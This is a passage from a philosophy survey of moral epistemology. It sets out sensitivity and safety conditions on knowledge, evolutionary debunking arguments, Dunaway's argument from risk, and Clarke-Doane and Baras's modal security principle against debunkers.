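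To show that these are the worlds that matter, Topey describes a belief that is safe from bad luck even though it fails the ordinary test. The name "Julius" refers to whoever actually invented the zip, if anyone did. Whitcomb Judson invented it, so Julius is Judson, but a rival nearly invented it first and died in an accident. Topey believes what he expresses by saying "Julius invented the zip if anyone did". In nearby possible worlds the rival invented the zip and Judson did not, and Topey stipulates that people there use "Julius" to refer to the inventor in our world. They think the name refers to their own inventor, so they wrongly believe that Julius invented the zip. Topey need not worry about making this mistake, because if it turned out that the rival had invented the zip, "Julius" would have been the rival's name all along, and the belief Topey expresses with his sentence would still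 be true.

The example is odd, since it is hard to see how people in another possible world could use a word to refer to ours. Even if we accept it, it shows only that a belief can fail the ordinary test without being true by luck. To use his reading against realists, Topey also needs beliefs that fail the epistemic test to be true only by luck, if they are true at all. The hypnotised woman's belief is a better example of this. She should take seriously the possibility that the digit is 4, and if it is, the hypnotist will have made her believe it is 9 anyway.

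Leng discusses a similar proposal by Matthew Bedke, which separates some necessary truths from others. Water is necessarily H2O, but if we turn out to be wrong about this, it will be hard to explain why so much evidence misled us. Bedke thinks we will have no such difficulty if we turn out to be wrong that pain is bad, because its being bad was never part of the explanation of why we believe it. His proposal seems to capture the worry about non-naturalism better than the standard account, on which both beliefs are vacuously sensitive.

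But cars are still a problem, because we aren't absolutely certain that atoms arranged like cars compose cars, and if it turned out that they don't, we could easily explain why everyone thought they did. Leng worries that Bedke's reading makes it too easy for beliefs to fail the test, including many we don't want to give up. Topey agrees that plain sensitivity fails because of cases like White's juror, and he defends a modified version elsewhere. How far his argument threatens realism depends on whether our moral principles can fail that version while the juror's belief and our belief in cars pass it.

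Leng also doubts that what remains is a test of whether our beliefs would vary with the facts. If we ask only how we could believe that pain is bad even if we are wrong about it in the actual world, we are pointing out that nothing connects the belief with the fact, and no longer comparing our world with others where the facts differ. Topey comes close to agreeing, since he calls sensitivity an imperfect proxy for the kind of connection between belief and fact that he thinks matters.

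## Safety and how easily moral beliefs could have differed

White's juror would have believed that nobody framed the defendant even if somebody had, so her belief is insensitive. But if nobody could easily have framed him, she could not easily have been wrong, which may be why she need not worry. Philosophers such as Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard propose that knowledge requires safety, meaning that the believer could not easily have been wrong. Safety depends only on possibilities close to the actual one.

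Clarke-Doane and Baras start by defining a belief that p as safe if the believer could not easily have had a false belief about whether p by the method she actually used. The definition mentions the method for the same reason the definition of sensitivity does. If her grandson could easily have been ill, the grandmother could easily have been wrong about his health by trusting her family, but not by looking at him, as she did.

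A true belief can fail to be safe in two ways. Suppose Anna reads on a sign that a café opens at eight, and it does. If the owner almost decided to open at nine and would have left the old sign up, the fact could easily have been different while Anna's belief stayed the same. If the sign is so faded that she could easily have read the eight as a six, her belief could easily have been different while the fact stayed the same.

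If a basic moral principle is true, it is necessarily true, so it could not have been false. So if killing people for fun is wrong, our belief that it is wrong is unsafe only if we could easily have believed something else. Whether we could have is partly an empirical question about how humans evolved and how their moral views have changed.

The simple definition counts too many beliefs in necessary truths as safe. In an example from Clarke-Doane and Baras, someone calculates tips by a bad rule that happens to give the right answer for 20 per cent of $9.98. Suppose the rule is to round the bill up to the next ten dollars and take a fifth. For $9.98 this gives $2.00, correct to the nearest cent. For $12.40 it gives $4.00, when the answer is $2.48. Her belief about $9.98 could not easily have been false, because the arithmetic could not have been different and the rule always gives $2.00 for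 that bill. But it would be odd to call the belief safe, since the bill could easily have been for a different amount.

They therefore add Williamson's requirement that the believer could not easily have had a false belief, by the same method, about any proposition similar enough to p. Dunaway (2016), in *Realism, Meta-semantics, and Risk*, makes the same point about someone who correctly guesses that 634 + 399 = 1033. She could not have been wrong in believing this, but she could easily have guessed 893, and that false belief is similar enough to keep her true belief from being knowledge.

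The clause also gives a better result than sensitivity did for the woman hypnotized into believing that the thousandth decimal digit of pi is 9. The next digit is 3, but the hypnotist would have made her believe that it was 9 too if he had asked her about that one instead. If he could easily have done so, her belief about the thousandth digit is unsafe.

Clarke-Doane and Baras admit they have no helpful account of what makes propositions similar enough, and Williamson seems to think nobody could give an informative one. This matters in ethics because some moral questions are much easier to get wrong than others. If a method could easily give us false beliefs about charging interest, and those beliefs are similar enough to beliefs about killing for fun, then even our belief that killing for fun is wrong is unsafe.

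### What full-blooded platonism secures

Field accepts that full-blooded platonism answers his challenge. Balaguer describes it as the view that every mathematical object that logically could exist does exist, and that a consistent theory is automatically about the objects of which it is true. Some objects obey the axiom of choice and others don't. Mathematicians who accept the axiom are right about the first, and if they had rejected it, they would have been right about the second. Balaguer wrote that we could "dream up" a mathematical object and, if we were consistent, we would have described a real one. Ordinary platonists, by contrast, think that most consistent mathematical theories are false, just as most consistent physical theories are.

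The view seems to show that if we had had different but consistent mathematical beliefs, they would still have been true. Clarke-Doane points out that this follows only if the mathematical objects also exist in the worlds where we have those other beliefs. He also thinks an answer to Field doesn't generally have to show this much. If we had seemed to see goblins, we would presumably have been deluded. This gives us no reason to distrust our eyes, because we could not easily have seemed to see goblins. The possibility of delusion would be worrying only if our perceptual beliefs could easily have been different.

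Clarke-Doane concludes that it is reasonable to ask for safety and that full-blooded platonism provides it. On this view, we could not easily have had false mathematical beliefs, no matter how easily we could have had different ones. This assumes that we could not easily have adopted inconsistent beliefs, which is not entirely obvious, since Gottlob Frege built his account of arithmetic on axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

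But an ordinary platonist may be able to show that our beliefs are safe too. If neither the mathematical truths nor our mathematical beliefs could easily have been different, it doesn't matter that most other consistent theories are false, because we could not easily have believed them. Clarke-Doane can't think of any other sense in which full-blooded platonism explains our reliability. If there is no other sense, Field has less reason than he thought to prefer full-blooded platonism to ordinary platonism.

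### Many equally true moralities

A moral realist could copy Balaguer and hold that for every consistent moral view there are properties that make it true. Suppose one community condemns all lending at interest and another allows it at a fair rate. On this view, the first community uses "wrong" to refer to a property that all loans at interest have, and the second uses it to refer to a different property that loans at a fair rate lack, so neither is mistaken. If we had grown up in the other community, our moral beliefs would have been different but just as true, so our beliefs would be safe however contingent their history was.

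The moral truths on this view still do not depend on what anyone thinks. Berry's *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, which discusses Clarke-Doane's 2020 book, calls this kind of independence "bare bones realism" and contrasts it with "objectivism". Many moral realists also want objectivism, since they think that people who approve of cruelty are wrong about the same thing we are right about. Clarke-Doane does not mind giving up objectivism in mathematics, at least in part. *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (Clarke-Doane 2024) combines realism about mathematics with pluralism about all of it except arithmetic.

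Clarke-Doane thinks pluralism in ethics would leave us with a practical problem. Nobody has to choose between the objects that obey the axiom of choice and those that don't, because mathematicians can study both. But someone who has to decide whether to kill one person to save five cannot both do it and not do it. Suppose she ought to do it. If pluralism is true, there is another property, which he calls "ought-twin", and she ought-twin not to do it. She may know both facts and still have to decide which to act on.

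Clarke-Doane argued for this in his 2020 book and again in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026). Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025) defends a realism on which there are very many properties for moral words to refer to. Clarke-Doane agrees that this realism is true and even "cheap". But if we had known only what we ought-twin to do and had acted on that knowledge, we would have done the wrong thing. For practical purposes, this would have been as bad as having false beliefs about what we ought to do.

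Clarke-Doane argues that it would not help a realist to reply that "ought" marks a more natural division among acts than "ought-twin" does. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to pick out the more natural property because the foods its members like all contain a certain chemical element. We would not conclude that this community has better taste. If "natural" is itself a normative word, then there is also a property of being natural-twin, and we have to decide which of the two to care about.

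Another reply is that knowing what we ought to do is settling what to do, so no further question remains. Clarke-Doane answers that "settling" either describes a fact or expresses a commitment. If it describes a fact, that fact has a twin too. If it expresses a commitment, the commitment, rather than the knowledge, closes the question.

He thinks the argument works against every view on which normative judgements state facts, including ordinary realism. He says that even if there were no twin properties, we could still ask whether to let the moral properties guide us. This seems less convincing. If someone is sure that she ought, all things considered, to save the five, and that no other property has an equal claim on her, it is hard to see what she could still be wondering about. The pluralist's problem is clearer, because on her view there are rival properties, and each makes some consistent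 moral view true.

So pluralism would make our moral beliefs safe, but it would also make their truth less important. A realist who wants moral truths to guide us has a reason to try the ordinary platonist's answer instead and argue that we could not easily have had different moral beliefs.

### The case for inevitability

Clarke-Doane finds it ironic that evolutionary debunking arguments supply much of what a moral realist needs to show that our moral beliefs are safe. If Street is right about natural selection, it would have led parents to think it bad to kill their children whether or not it was bad, so they could not easily have thought otherwise. If it is also a necessary truth that killing one's children is bad, they could not easily have been wrong. An evolutionary debunking argument against our beliefs about some subject is therefore a tentative sign that a realist about that subject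 can show those beliefs to be safe.

Clarke-Doane argues that when debunkers explain our moral beliefs without assuming that those beliefs are true, they give us no reason to think the beliefs could easily have been different. Such an explanation can even show that we were almost certain to have them. He does not himself claim that we were bound to have our basic moral beliefs.

There seems to be a strong case that some moral beliefs were inevitable. Human children are helpless for years, so ancestors who did not care whether their children lived would have had few descendants. Our ancestors also depended on one another. Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, cites recent empirical work suggesting that selection favoured the human moral sense mainly because it promoted cooperation within small tribes. It is hard to imagine such a tribe lasting long if its members thought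 it fine to kill one another for fun.

However, *Evolution and the Epistemological Challenge to Moral Realism* argues that selection most likely gave us very general dispositions to respond to things like harm, fairness and purity, rather than beliefs. On Horn's view, culture, learning and reflection then shape these dispositions in different ways. This is how people can come to judge that they must die for their country, even though doing so doesn't improve their own chances of having children. It could also explain why we think it wrong to hurt small children who aren't related to us. If most of the children our ancestors met were relatives, selection could have favored a disposition to be gentle with all of them.

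Clarke-Doane notices a similar gap in the mathematical case. Evolution most clearly supports the idea that we would have certain beliefs about the number and shape of things around us, such as how many lions there are. Beliefs about numbers themselves do not seem to have been inevitable. He suggests that realists might close the gap by arguing that pure mathematics, together with principles connecting it to lions and other things, is the best theory of what we already believe about our surroundings. A moral realist needs to connect a tendency to protect children with the belief that hurting them is wrong. This may be a small step for creatures who can talk and who blame each other, but the tendency doesn't settle which children the belief covers or what may outweigh it.

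### From core beliefs to moral theories

Even if we were bound to have some moral beliefs, there would be few of them, and realists usually hope to know more. Clarke-Doane gives an argument about mathematics that would extend the safety of our core beliefs to our theories, and he thinks that we may be able to do the same in ethics:

1. Our core moral beliefs are safe.
2. Our moral theories are the best way of making systematic sense of those beliefs.
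3. Our way of choosing the best theory is safe, which means that it could not easily lead us from truths to a false theory.
4. So our belief in our moral theories is safe.

If a theory is not clearly the best, the second premise fails, but then a realist should not believe the theory. Clarke-Doane illustrates this with the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Most mathematical realists neither accept nor reject it, because neither it nor its negation seems to belong to the uniquely best system.

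A moral realist would have to be agnostic about much more. Utilitarians and their opponents agree that killing people for fun is wrong and that parents should look after their children, but they disagree about whether to kill one person to save five. If both views can accommodate our core beliefs, the argument does not show that either side's answer is safe. The same is probably true of many questions about animals, punishment and future people.

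The third premise is also harder to defend in ethics than in science. Clarke-Doane thinks Field would presumably accept it for science, since Field is a realist about scientific theories. But when scientists choose a poor theory, its predictions often fail. On the non-naturalist's view, moral facts have no effects, so a poor moral theory can't be exposed in a similar way.

Moral theorists also use their theories to correct the beliefs they started from. The utilitarian whom Horn describes accepts that evolution gave us mostly true moral beliefs, but thinks it misled us into believing that we have only weak obligations to distant strangers. If she is right, we may have been as likely to form this false belief as any of the true ones. A belief that we were bound to hold is safe only if it is true, so a realist who revises her core beliefs has to admit that they are not safe just because we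 were bound to hold them.

### Bees, cultures and disagreement

Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people were raised in the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Debunkers often use this example to show that our moral beliefs depend on which species we happen to be. Andreas Mogensen's Oxford thesis, *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, discusses this idea under the heading of "phyletic contingency" and connects it with disagreement.

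The bee example is a weak argument that our beliefs are unsafe. Our ancestors and those of bees separated more than five hundred million years ago, so a world where creatures like us live in hives is presumably very far from ours. Those creatures also might not disagree with us. Killing a brother might have quite different effects in a hive, so a principle that condemns it among humans might not apply there.

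Cultural change is more worrying because it does not require us to imagine another species. Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, whom Clarke-Doane and Baras quote, appealed in 2012 to cultural group selection. Roughly, societies compete, and those whose norms make their members cooperate well tend to grow or be imitated. According to Braddock and his colleagues, this has produced different moral systems that solve the same problem of getting societies "to function as adaptive corporate units". So one type of process can easily lead to different moralities, and a different society prevailing might have been enough to give us other norms.

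Biologists and anthropologists dispute how much cultural group selection explains. The commentary *The disunity of cultural group selection* (2016) distinguishes three ways in which institutions change: demographic selection, migration, and the spread of customs from one group to another. It argues that the three have little in common and that two of them lack the key features of group selection. But it accepts that norms vary and change, which is enough for debunkers to show that we could have had different norms.

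It is less clear how deep the variation goes. Horn mentions how much American attitudes towards women and racial minorities have changed over the last 150 years, a change that evolution is not the best way to explain. If someone alive today had been born into the same family in 1870, she would probably have had quite different views about who should vote or whom people may marry, but she would still have thought that parents should feed their children. And if different moral systems all solve the problem of getting people to cooperate, we should expect them to have something in common. So the evidence seems to threaten our beliefs about who counts morally and what people owe to outsiders more than our belief that it is wrong to kill our neighbours for fun.

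Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that contingency could be a problem for realists. In a footnote citing a 2016 paper by Max Barkhausen, they say that if the true explanation of our moral beliefs could easily have been different, we soon have reason to think that the beliefs could have been too. They add that this doesn't depend on whether the explanation leaves out moral truths. That seems right, so a debunker who wants to argue that our moral beliefs are unsafe should focus less on natural selection and more on history and anthropology.

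Moral disagreement is evidence of the same kind, although Clarke-Doane notes that philosophers dispute whether it undermines our beliefs at all. Suppose your neighbour thinks that eating meat is wrong and you think it isn't, and you are equally careful and well informed. One of you is mistaken. Even if she is the one who is mistaken, it can seem that you might easily have come to agree with her. But she may have reached her view by a different method, in which case her mistake doesn't show that your own method could easily have misled you.

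### What counts as the same method

Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised this difficulty, known as the generality problem, in 1998 against reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. When Anna sees that it is raining, we can describe the process as using her eyes, looking through a window, or looking through a dirty window at dusk. These processes are not equally reliable, and nothing obvious makes one of them the process she used. Clarke-Doane and Baras say that arguably every serious theory of knowledge or justification faces some version of the problem, so they do not think it is a special objection to theirs. But we still need some answer before we can tell whether our moral beliefs are safe.

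Dunaway shows why safety has to distinguish between ways of forming a belief. You see a friend walk past your office door and so come to know that she is in town. If you had not looked up, you would have believed that she was away, because she lives in another city. You could easily have made this mistake, but your actual belief is still safe because you would have formed the mistaken one in a very different way.

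Dunaway says the same about someone who witnesses a murder and judges that it was wrong. She might have judged otherwise had she not paid attention, or had she grown up with a very different moral sensibility. He does not deny that these possibilities are close. He thinks her belief is still safe because, in those cases, she would have reached the mistaken judgment by a process not much like the one she actually used.

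Much depends on how we describe that process. Imagine Ruth, who lives in Ohio in 1850 and believes that slavery is wrong. Her parents nearly settled across the river in Kentucky, where her cousins grew up believing that it is permissible. The table gives four descriptions of how she formed her belief.

| Ruth's method | What it could easily have led her to believe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | That slavery is permissible | Unsafe |
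| Accepting the moral views of the people around her | That slavery is permissible, had her parents settled in Kentucky | Unsafe |
| Thinking about what slavery does to people, with the sympathies she has | That slavery is wrong | Safe, unless she could easily go wrong about similar questions |
| Going through exactly the steps that led her to this belief | That slavery is wrong | Safe |

The last description is too narrow, because it would make the hypnotised woman's belief about pi safe, along with any true guess at a sum. The first description is false of Ruth, who did not guess. The dispute is mostly between the other two. Dunaway's treatment of the murder suggests the third, while Braddock and his colleagues have to describe the method more broadly, because they count the histories of very different societies as instances of one process. Counting them this way is harder to defend if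 those societies came by their norms through mechanisms that have little in common.

The third description also has a problem, because Ruth's cousins could say that they too have thought about what slavery does to people, guided by their own sympathies. Her method is better than theirs only because her sympathies are better, and she has those sympathies because her parents settled in Ohio. A realist can say that her sympathies are better, since anyone who applies Field's argument about mathematics to ethics grants, for the sake of argument, that our moral beliefs are mostly true. But it still seems lucky that Ruth has a good method. This is close to Schechter's question of how we came to have a reliable way of forming moral beliefs, and showing that a belief is safe does not answer that question.

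Dunaway concedes that his reply about the murder may not work in every case where we could easily have had different moral beliefs. He concludes only that realism is compatible with some moral knowledge, and leaves open how much.

### Dunaway's argument from risk

Dunaway also gives his own argument, in which the believer's method hardly changes. He takes realism about a subject to be the view that its properties are highly fundamental, as mass and charge are, and he thinks such properties are easy to refer to. If a community also applies "gold" to some lumps of fool's gold, they still refer to gold and are sometimes mistaken. But if they apply "salad" to couscous dishes, they are not mistaken, because their word just means something slightly different from ours. For a realist, "ought" should behave like "gold". If one community says that we ought to do whatever maximises happiness, and another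 makes exceptions to protect people's autonomy, they seem to disagree about the same thing.

But some changes in how people use "ought" would change what it refers to. Say Alice ought to give a tenth of her income to charity, and you believe this. Suppose people around you had come to use "ought" only for what a typical person could do without serious distress, and that a typical person in Alice's position could not give that much without such distress. What your words mean depends partly on how other people use them, so your "ought" would have referred to a different property, one that Alice's giving lacks. You would have said "Alice ought to give" for the same reasons as you do now, but the belief you expressed would have been false.

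Dunaway calls this the Argument from Risk. In outline, it goes as follows:

1. "Ought" keeps its reference through small changes in use but not through every large one.
2. If so, it could easily have referred to something other than obligation.
3. If it could easily have done that, we could easily have had false normative beliefs.
4. If we could easily have had false normative beliefs, our actual ones are not knowledge.

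The belief you would have had about Alice concerns a different property, but Dunaway counts it as similar enough because it plays the same part in motivating you and leading you to praise or blame people. You would also have formed it in almost the same way. So a realist can't dismiss it as she could dismiss the mistake about the friend who was in town.

However, Dunaway thinks that the second premise may be false of us, depending on how near our use of "ought" is to the point where its reference would change. A community far from that point could not easily have reached it. The community might easily have been somewhat nearer, and from there it might easily have crossed over, but it doesn't follow that it might easily have crossed over from where it actually is. Dunaway compares this to going to a party where you might bet $10. You risk losing the money if you bet, but not just by going.

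So realists may have moral knowledge, but Dunaway thinks there is a strong, though perhaps not decisive, case that they can never know that they have it. Even if "ought" could not easily have referred to something else, we could easily have been in a situation where it could easily have done so. In that situation we would not have known that Alice ought to give, and we would have been wrong to believe that we knew it. By the standard of safety, then, we don't know now that we know it.

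This last step seems to assume that we are never very far from the point where the reference of "ought" would change. If we are far enough away, we could not easily have been even in a situation where a change was a risk. A realist could therefore hope to know that she has moral knowledge. But she would need some reason to think that our use of "ought" is that secure, and Dunaway gives no way of finding out where the point lies.

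## The modal security principle and the argument built on it

A realist may be unable to show that our moral beliefs are safe, since it is hard to find out how easily they could have been different. But debunkers must also show why learning where our moral beliefs came from should take away our justification for them. Clarke-Doane proposes a condition that evidence must meet to undermine a belief, and he argues that the debunkers' evidence does not meet it.

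### Harman's Thesis and Debunkers' Thesis

Gilbert Harman wrote in *The Nature of Morality* (1977) that scientists typically appeal to mathematical principles to explain the observations that support a physical theory, but that we never seem to need moral principles in this way. Suppose Anna sees a man kick a dog and immediately thinks that this is wrong. We can explain her thought by what she saw, how she grew up and how humans evolved, without adding that the kick really was wrong.

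Clarke-Doane and Baras use the name "Harman's Thesis" for the claim that the best explanation of why we have our moral beliefs does not imply that they are true. Debunkers' Thesis is the further claim that knowing this undermines those beliefs, at least if they are about the independent facts that realists believe in.

If a basic moral principle is necessary, there is no possible world where the explanation of our beliefs is correct and the principle is false, so in one sense every explanation implies it. We should therefore read Harman's Thesis as saying that the explanation doesn't include the principle among its assumptions and that we can't derive the principle from those assumptions by logic alone.

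Few of the realists at issue here would deny Harman's Thesis. Clarke-Doane thinks that the evolutionary explanation of our moral beliefs may well be inadequate, but that some explanation must exist and will presumably be neutral about whether the beliefs are true. Non-naturalists already accept that moral facts do not explain our moral beliefs, so their dispute with debunkers is about Debunkers' Thesis.

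Street sometimes directs her argument at realism instead of at our moral beliefs. Clarke-Doane replies with the example of a man who tells us about a new species of bird, and who we then learn did so because he is a pathological liar. We should stop believing what he said about the bird, but we have no reason to stop believing that facts about birds are independent of what we think. This seems right about the liar, but it may not answer Street. She thinks realism about value makes it hard to see how anyone could be right about value, a problem that realism about birds does not have.

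Harman's Thesis may still matter in another way, by depriving realists of an argument from science. If the best explanation of what we observe required moral truths, realists could argue for those truths as many platonists argue for numbers. But non-naturalists never relied on this argument, and Clarke-Doane thinks that debunkers have confused arguing for our moral beliefs with explaining why they are reliable. An argument from science would not explain their reliability anyway. Even if science requires arithmetic, we can still wonder how mathematicians' beliefs come to match the facts about numbers.

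### The wordings of 2015 and 2016

According to the 2015 wording of modal security, information can undermine our beliefs about a subject only if it gives us some reason to believe that they are not both safe and sensitive. Clarke-Doane's thought was that if our beliefs are safe and sensitive, they were all but bound to be true. He asks how information could oblige us to give up beliefs if it doesn't threaten our judgement that they were all but bound to be true.

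This wording also covers rebutting evidence, because evidence that a belief is false is evidence that it is neither safe nor sensitive.

The same fact makes the 2015 wording too easy for a debunker to accept. She can say that Harman's Thesis makes our moral beliefs doubtful, and therefore makes their safety doubtful too. To prevent this, Clarke-Doane added the word "by" in 2016. On the revised version, if information undermines all of our beliefs of a certain kind, it does so by giving us reason to doubt that those beliefs are both sensitive and safe. A debunker therefore has to find a reason to doubt the sensitivity or safety of our moral beliefs before she can conclude that we should give them up. Clarke-Doane sums this up by saying that there is no such thing as a "non-modal underminer".

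The 2016 principle applies only to undermining, because rebutting evidence works differently. It also applies only to evidence against a whole kind of belief, which is what debunkers claim to have, so its scope depends on what counts as a kind. Clarke-Doane has no account of what distinguishes moral beliefs, which seem to be a kind, from "the last belief I got from this machine", which does not. He concedes that if there is no principled difference, modal security "may not get off the ground".

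### A single belief, and direct reasons

*Modal Security*, which Clarke-Doane and Baras published online in 2019 and in print in 2021, starts from the simpler principle that if evidence undermines our belief that p, it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. "Or" here means that a reason to doubt either one is enough. The phrase "both sensitive and safe" had much the same effect, because a reason to doubt that a belief has one of these features is a reason to doubt that it has both.

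This version is about one belief at a time, so it also applies when evidence threatens only one, as when Anna learns that her timetable has a misprint in the line for her train. It doesn't mention kinds of belief, but we face the difficulty about kinds again when we ask which matters are similar enough to count for safety.

The new version also leaves out the word "by", and Clarke-Doane and Baras see that this could make the principle trivial. Many people find it plausible that evidence defeats a belief only if it is a reason to doubt that the belief is true. Any reason to doubt that a belief is true is also a reason to doubt that it is safe and sensitive. The principle would then be correct but misleading, because we would never need to ask what we believe in other possible worlds.

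They avoid this result by distinguishing direct reasons from indirect ones. Suppose Abe, whom you trust, tells you that a bridge is closed, and you believe him. If Ben then tells you that it is open, you have a direct reason to doubt that it is closed. If Ben instead tells you that Abe is unreliable, you have a direct reason to doubt that believing Abe is a safe or sensitive way of forming beliefs, but only an indirect reason to doubt that the bridge is closed. On this view, rebutting evidence would give us a direct reason to doubt that a belief is true. Undermining evidence would always give us a direct reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe, a principle they call Modal Security2.

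Clarke-Doane and Baras then give a counterexample to Modal Security2. Suppose you trusted Abe only because Ben had vouched for him, and now Cas, who is otherwise trustworthy, tells you that Ben is unreliable. You should become less sure that the bridge is closed. But Cas said nothing about Abe, so you have only an indirect reason to doubt that beliefs based on Abe's word are safe.

Modal Security3 makes room for this case. It says that if evidence undermines our belief that p, then either it gives us a direct reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe, or it undermines our belief that the belief that p is safe and sensitive. The steps in the example are as follows:

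1. Cas gives you a direct reason to doubt that beliefs based on Ben's word are safe or sensitive.
2. One of those beliefs is that Abe is reliable, so Cas undermines it.
3. You thought that your belief about the bridge was safe and sensitive only because you thought that Abe was reliable, so Cas undermines this thought too.
4. Your belief about the bridge therefore meets the second part of the condition.

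The principle is recursive, so we can apply it again to the belief mentioned in its second part. Taken literally, it would allow an endless chain in which the evidence undermines a belief, then the belief that this belief is secure, then the belief that the second belief is secure, and so on. Clarke-Doane and Baras intend to exclude this, since they say the chain must end in a direct reason to doubt safety or sensitivity.

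It isn't always clear which reasons are direct. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine that witnesses say they saw you commit a robbery in Tiberias. Proof that you were in Sepphoris at the time looks like direct evidence that you are innocent, while proof that the witnesses were there looks like indirect evidence, because it only discredits their testimony. But your alibi shows that you are innocent only given background knowledge, such as that nobody can be in two towns at once. And if we may use background knowledge, discrediting the witnesses also supports your innocence, since most people did not commit this robbery. So the difference may be one of degree, in which case there may be no definite answer about whether some evidence satisfies Modal Security3. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that anyone who distinguishes undermining from rebutting evidence has the same problem.

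These principles give only a necessary condition for evidence to undermine a belief, so evidence can meet it and leave our justification intact. For example, you might learn that a mad scientist decided last night to put your brain in a vat unless a die landed on six, and that it did. You could easily have been a brain in a vat with false beliefs about your hands. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that a brain in a vat might count as using a different method, but they still find it plausible that you needn't give up your belief that you have hands. White's juror example supports a similar point about sensitivity.

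### Reasons to accept the principle

In their argument, Clarke-Doane and Baras suggest a "translation" between the conditions for knowledge and those for justification. If evidence gives us no reason to doubt that a justified belief meets the conditions for knowledge, it can't take away the belief's justification. Suppose also that a justified belief which is both safe and sensitive counts as knowledge. Then evidence can't undermine a belief if it isn't evidence against that belief and gives us no reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive.

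Clarke-Doane connects this with Gettier's puzzle. Smith's belief about the Ford and Barcelona is true only by coincidence, and if he learned this, he would lose his justification for it. Perhaps the coincidences that keep a true belief from being knowledge are the same ones that would undermine the belief if we discovered them.

The weak point of this argument is the assumption that safety and sensitivity are enough to turn a justified belief into knowledge. A philosopher who thinks knowledge requires something more can accept the translation and reject modal security. For instance, *Debunking, epistemic achievement, and undermining defeat* argues that the principle is false if knowledge is an achievement that comes from a person's intellectual virtues. Explanationists, who require an explanatory connection between belief and fact, can make the same reply.

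The other argument is that modal security fits clear cases of undermining. Suppose you learn that your belief about who won at Waterloo came from a pill that makes some people believe Napoleon won and others believe he lost, with no way of predicting which. Learning this undermines your belief. It also gives you reason to think you could easily have believed the opposite, and so to doubt that your belief is safe.

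A tendency to overrate oneself raises a different problem. Paul thinks he is a better driver than most people, then reads that nearly all drivers think this about themselves, however badly they drive. He has no reason to think he could easily have had a lower opinion of his driving. But he does have reason to think he would have had the same opinion if he had been a poor driver, so he should doubt that his belief is sensitive.

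This second case depends on the possibility that Paul was a poor driver. If he had instead been bound to believe a necessary truth, we could not say that he would have believed it had it been false, at least on the standard account of such conditionals. Critics look for counterexamples in cases of that kind, which are also the most like our belief in a basic moral principle. The pill and driver cases therefore give modal security less support when it is applied to necessary truths, which is where the realist most needs it.

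Because the principle mentions both safety and sensitivity, it may appeal to philosophers who accept only one of these conditions. Someone who thinks safety matters but sensitivity doesn't may believe that undermining evidence must always be a reason to doubt safety. If so, she should also accept the weaker claim that it must be a reason to doubt either safety or sensitivity. Debunkers too have often argued as if they accepted this claim. Joyce has said that moral judgements come from a process that doesn't track the truth, and he explained tracking in terms of sensitivity. Braddock and his colleagues seem to have had safety in mind. More recently, according to Clarke-Doane and Baras, debunkers have increasingly defended their thesis by denying modal security.

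### The argument against Debunkers' Thesis

We can now set out the argument that Clarke-Doane and Baras base on the principle:

1. The best explanation of our moral beliefs does not imply that they are true. (Harman's Thesis)
2. Learning this gives us no reason to think that our moral beliefs are false. (Debunkers agree.)
3. So if it gives us reason to doubt that the beliefs are safe or sensitive, it must give us reason to doubt that they are safe or sensitive if true.
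4. It gives us no reason to think that true basic moral principles could easily have been false. (This depends on necessity.)
5. It gives us no reason to think that we could easily have had different basic moral beliefs. (This depends on stability.)
6. So it gives us no reason to doubt that our moral beliefs are safe.
7. It gives us no reason to doubt that they are sensitive, because beliefs in necessary truths are automatically sensitive, and if an act we rightly condemn had not been wrong, it would have differed in non-moral ways that we would have noticed. (For principles, this depends on necessity.)
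8. Evidence undermines a belief only if it gives us reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. (Modal security)
9. So learning Harman's Thesis does not undermine our moral beliefs, and Debunkers' Thesis is false.

The fifth step is only that Harman's Thesis gives us no reason to think that our moral beliefs aren't stable. It doesn't require that they are stable, so a realist can use the argument even if she can't answer Field by showing that her beliefs are safe.

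Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine an all-knowing and benevolent being telling someone that if Harman's Thesis is true, her moral beliefs are unsafe. Harman's Thesis would then give her a reason to doubt that they are safe. But the argument is about people in our situation, who have been told no such thing. It also assumes that no non-moral belief is similar enough to a moral belief for a mistake about one to make the other unsafe.

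The seventh step is less secure than the steps about safety. The standard account of conditionals with impossible antecedents may be wrong, or basic principles may be necessary only in Fine's weaker sense. In either case, our beliefs in those principles may be insensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras give the same reply that Clarke-Doane gave with the example of cars, but they use our beliefs about which physical states go with which conscious experiences.

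This answer changes the argument. If our beliefs in moral principles are insensitive in this way, we have reason to doubt that they are sensitive. They may then meet the necessary condition for being undermined, so the realist can't use modal security to defend them. She has to rely instead on the separate claim that this kind of insensitivity can't undermine a belief without leading to scepticism about much else, and she could make that claim without appealing to modal security.

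The wording of the principle used in the eighth step also matters. Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, argue that the translation and the clear cases support nothing stronger than Basic Security, their name for the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it makes us unjustified in believing that the belief is secure, meaning both safe and sensitive. They find this principle highly plausible but think debunkers can accept it too.

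Their example is Dan's belief that promises create obligations. If he is justified in thinking that this belief is safe, this is partly because he is justified in thinking that promises could not easily have failed to create obligations, which is itself a moral belief. If Harman's Thesis undermined all of Dan's moral beliefs, it would undermine this one too, and he would no longer be justified in thinking that any of them is safe. Debunkers' Thesis would then satisfy Basic Security.

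So the argument needs a stronger principle that rules this out, such as the 2016 version with "by" or one that requires direct reasons. A debunker can fairly ask why she should accept it. The pill case is a clear example of undermining, but it fits Basic Security equally well, because someone who learns about the pill loses her justification for thinking that her belief about Waterloo is secure.

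### Limits that its defenders accept

Even if every step is correct, the argument does not show that our moral beliefs are true or justified. It assumes that they are true and were initially justified. Clarke-Doane thinks debunkers grant both assumptions, as Field does for mathematics.

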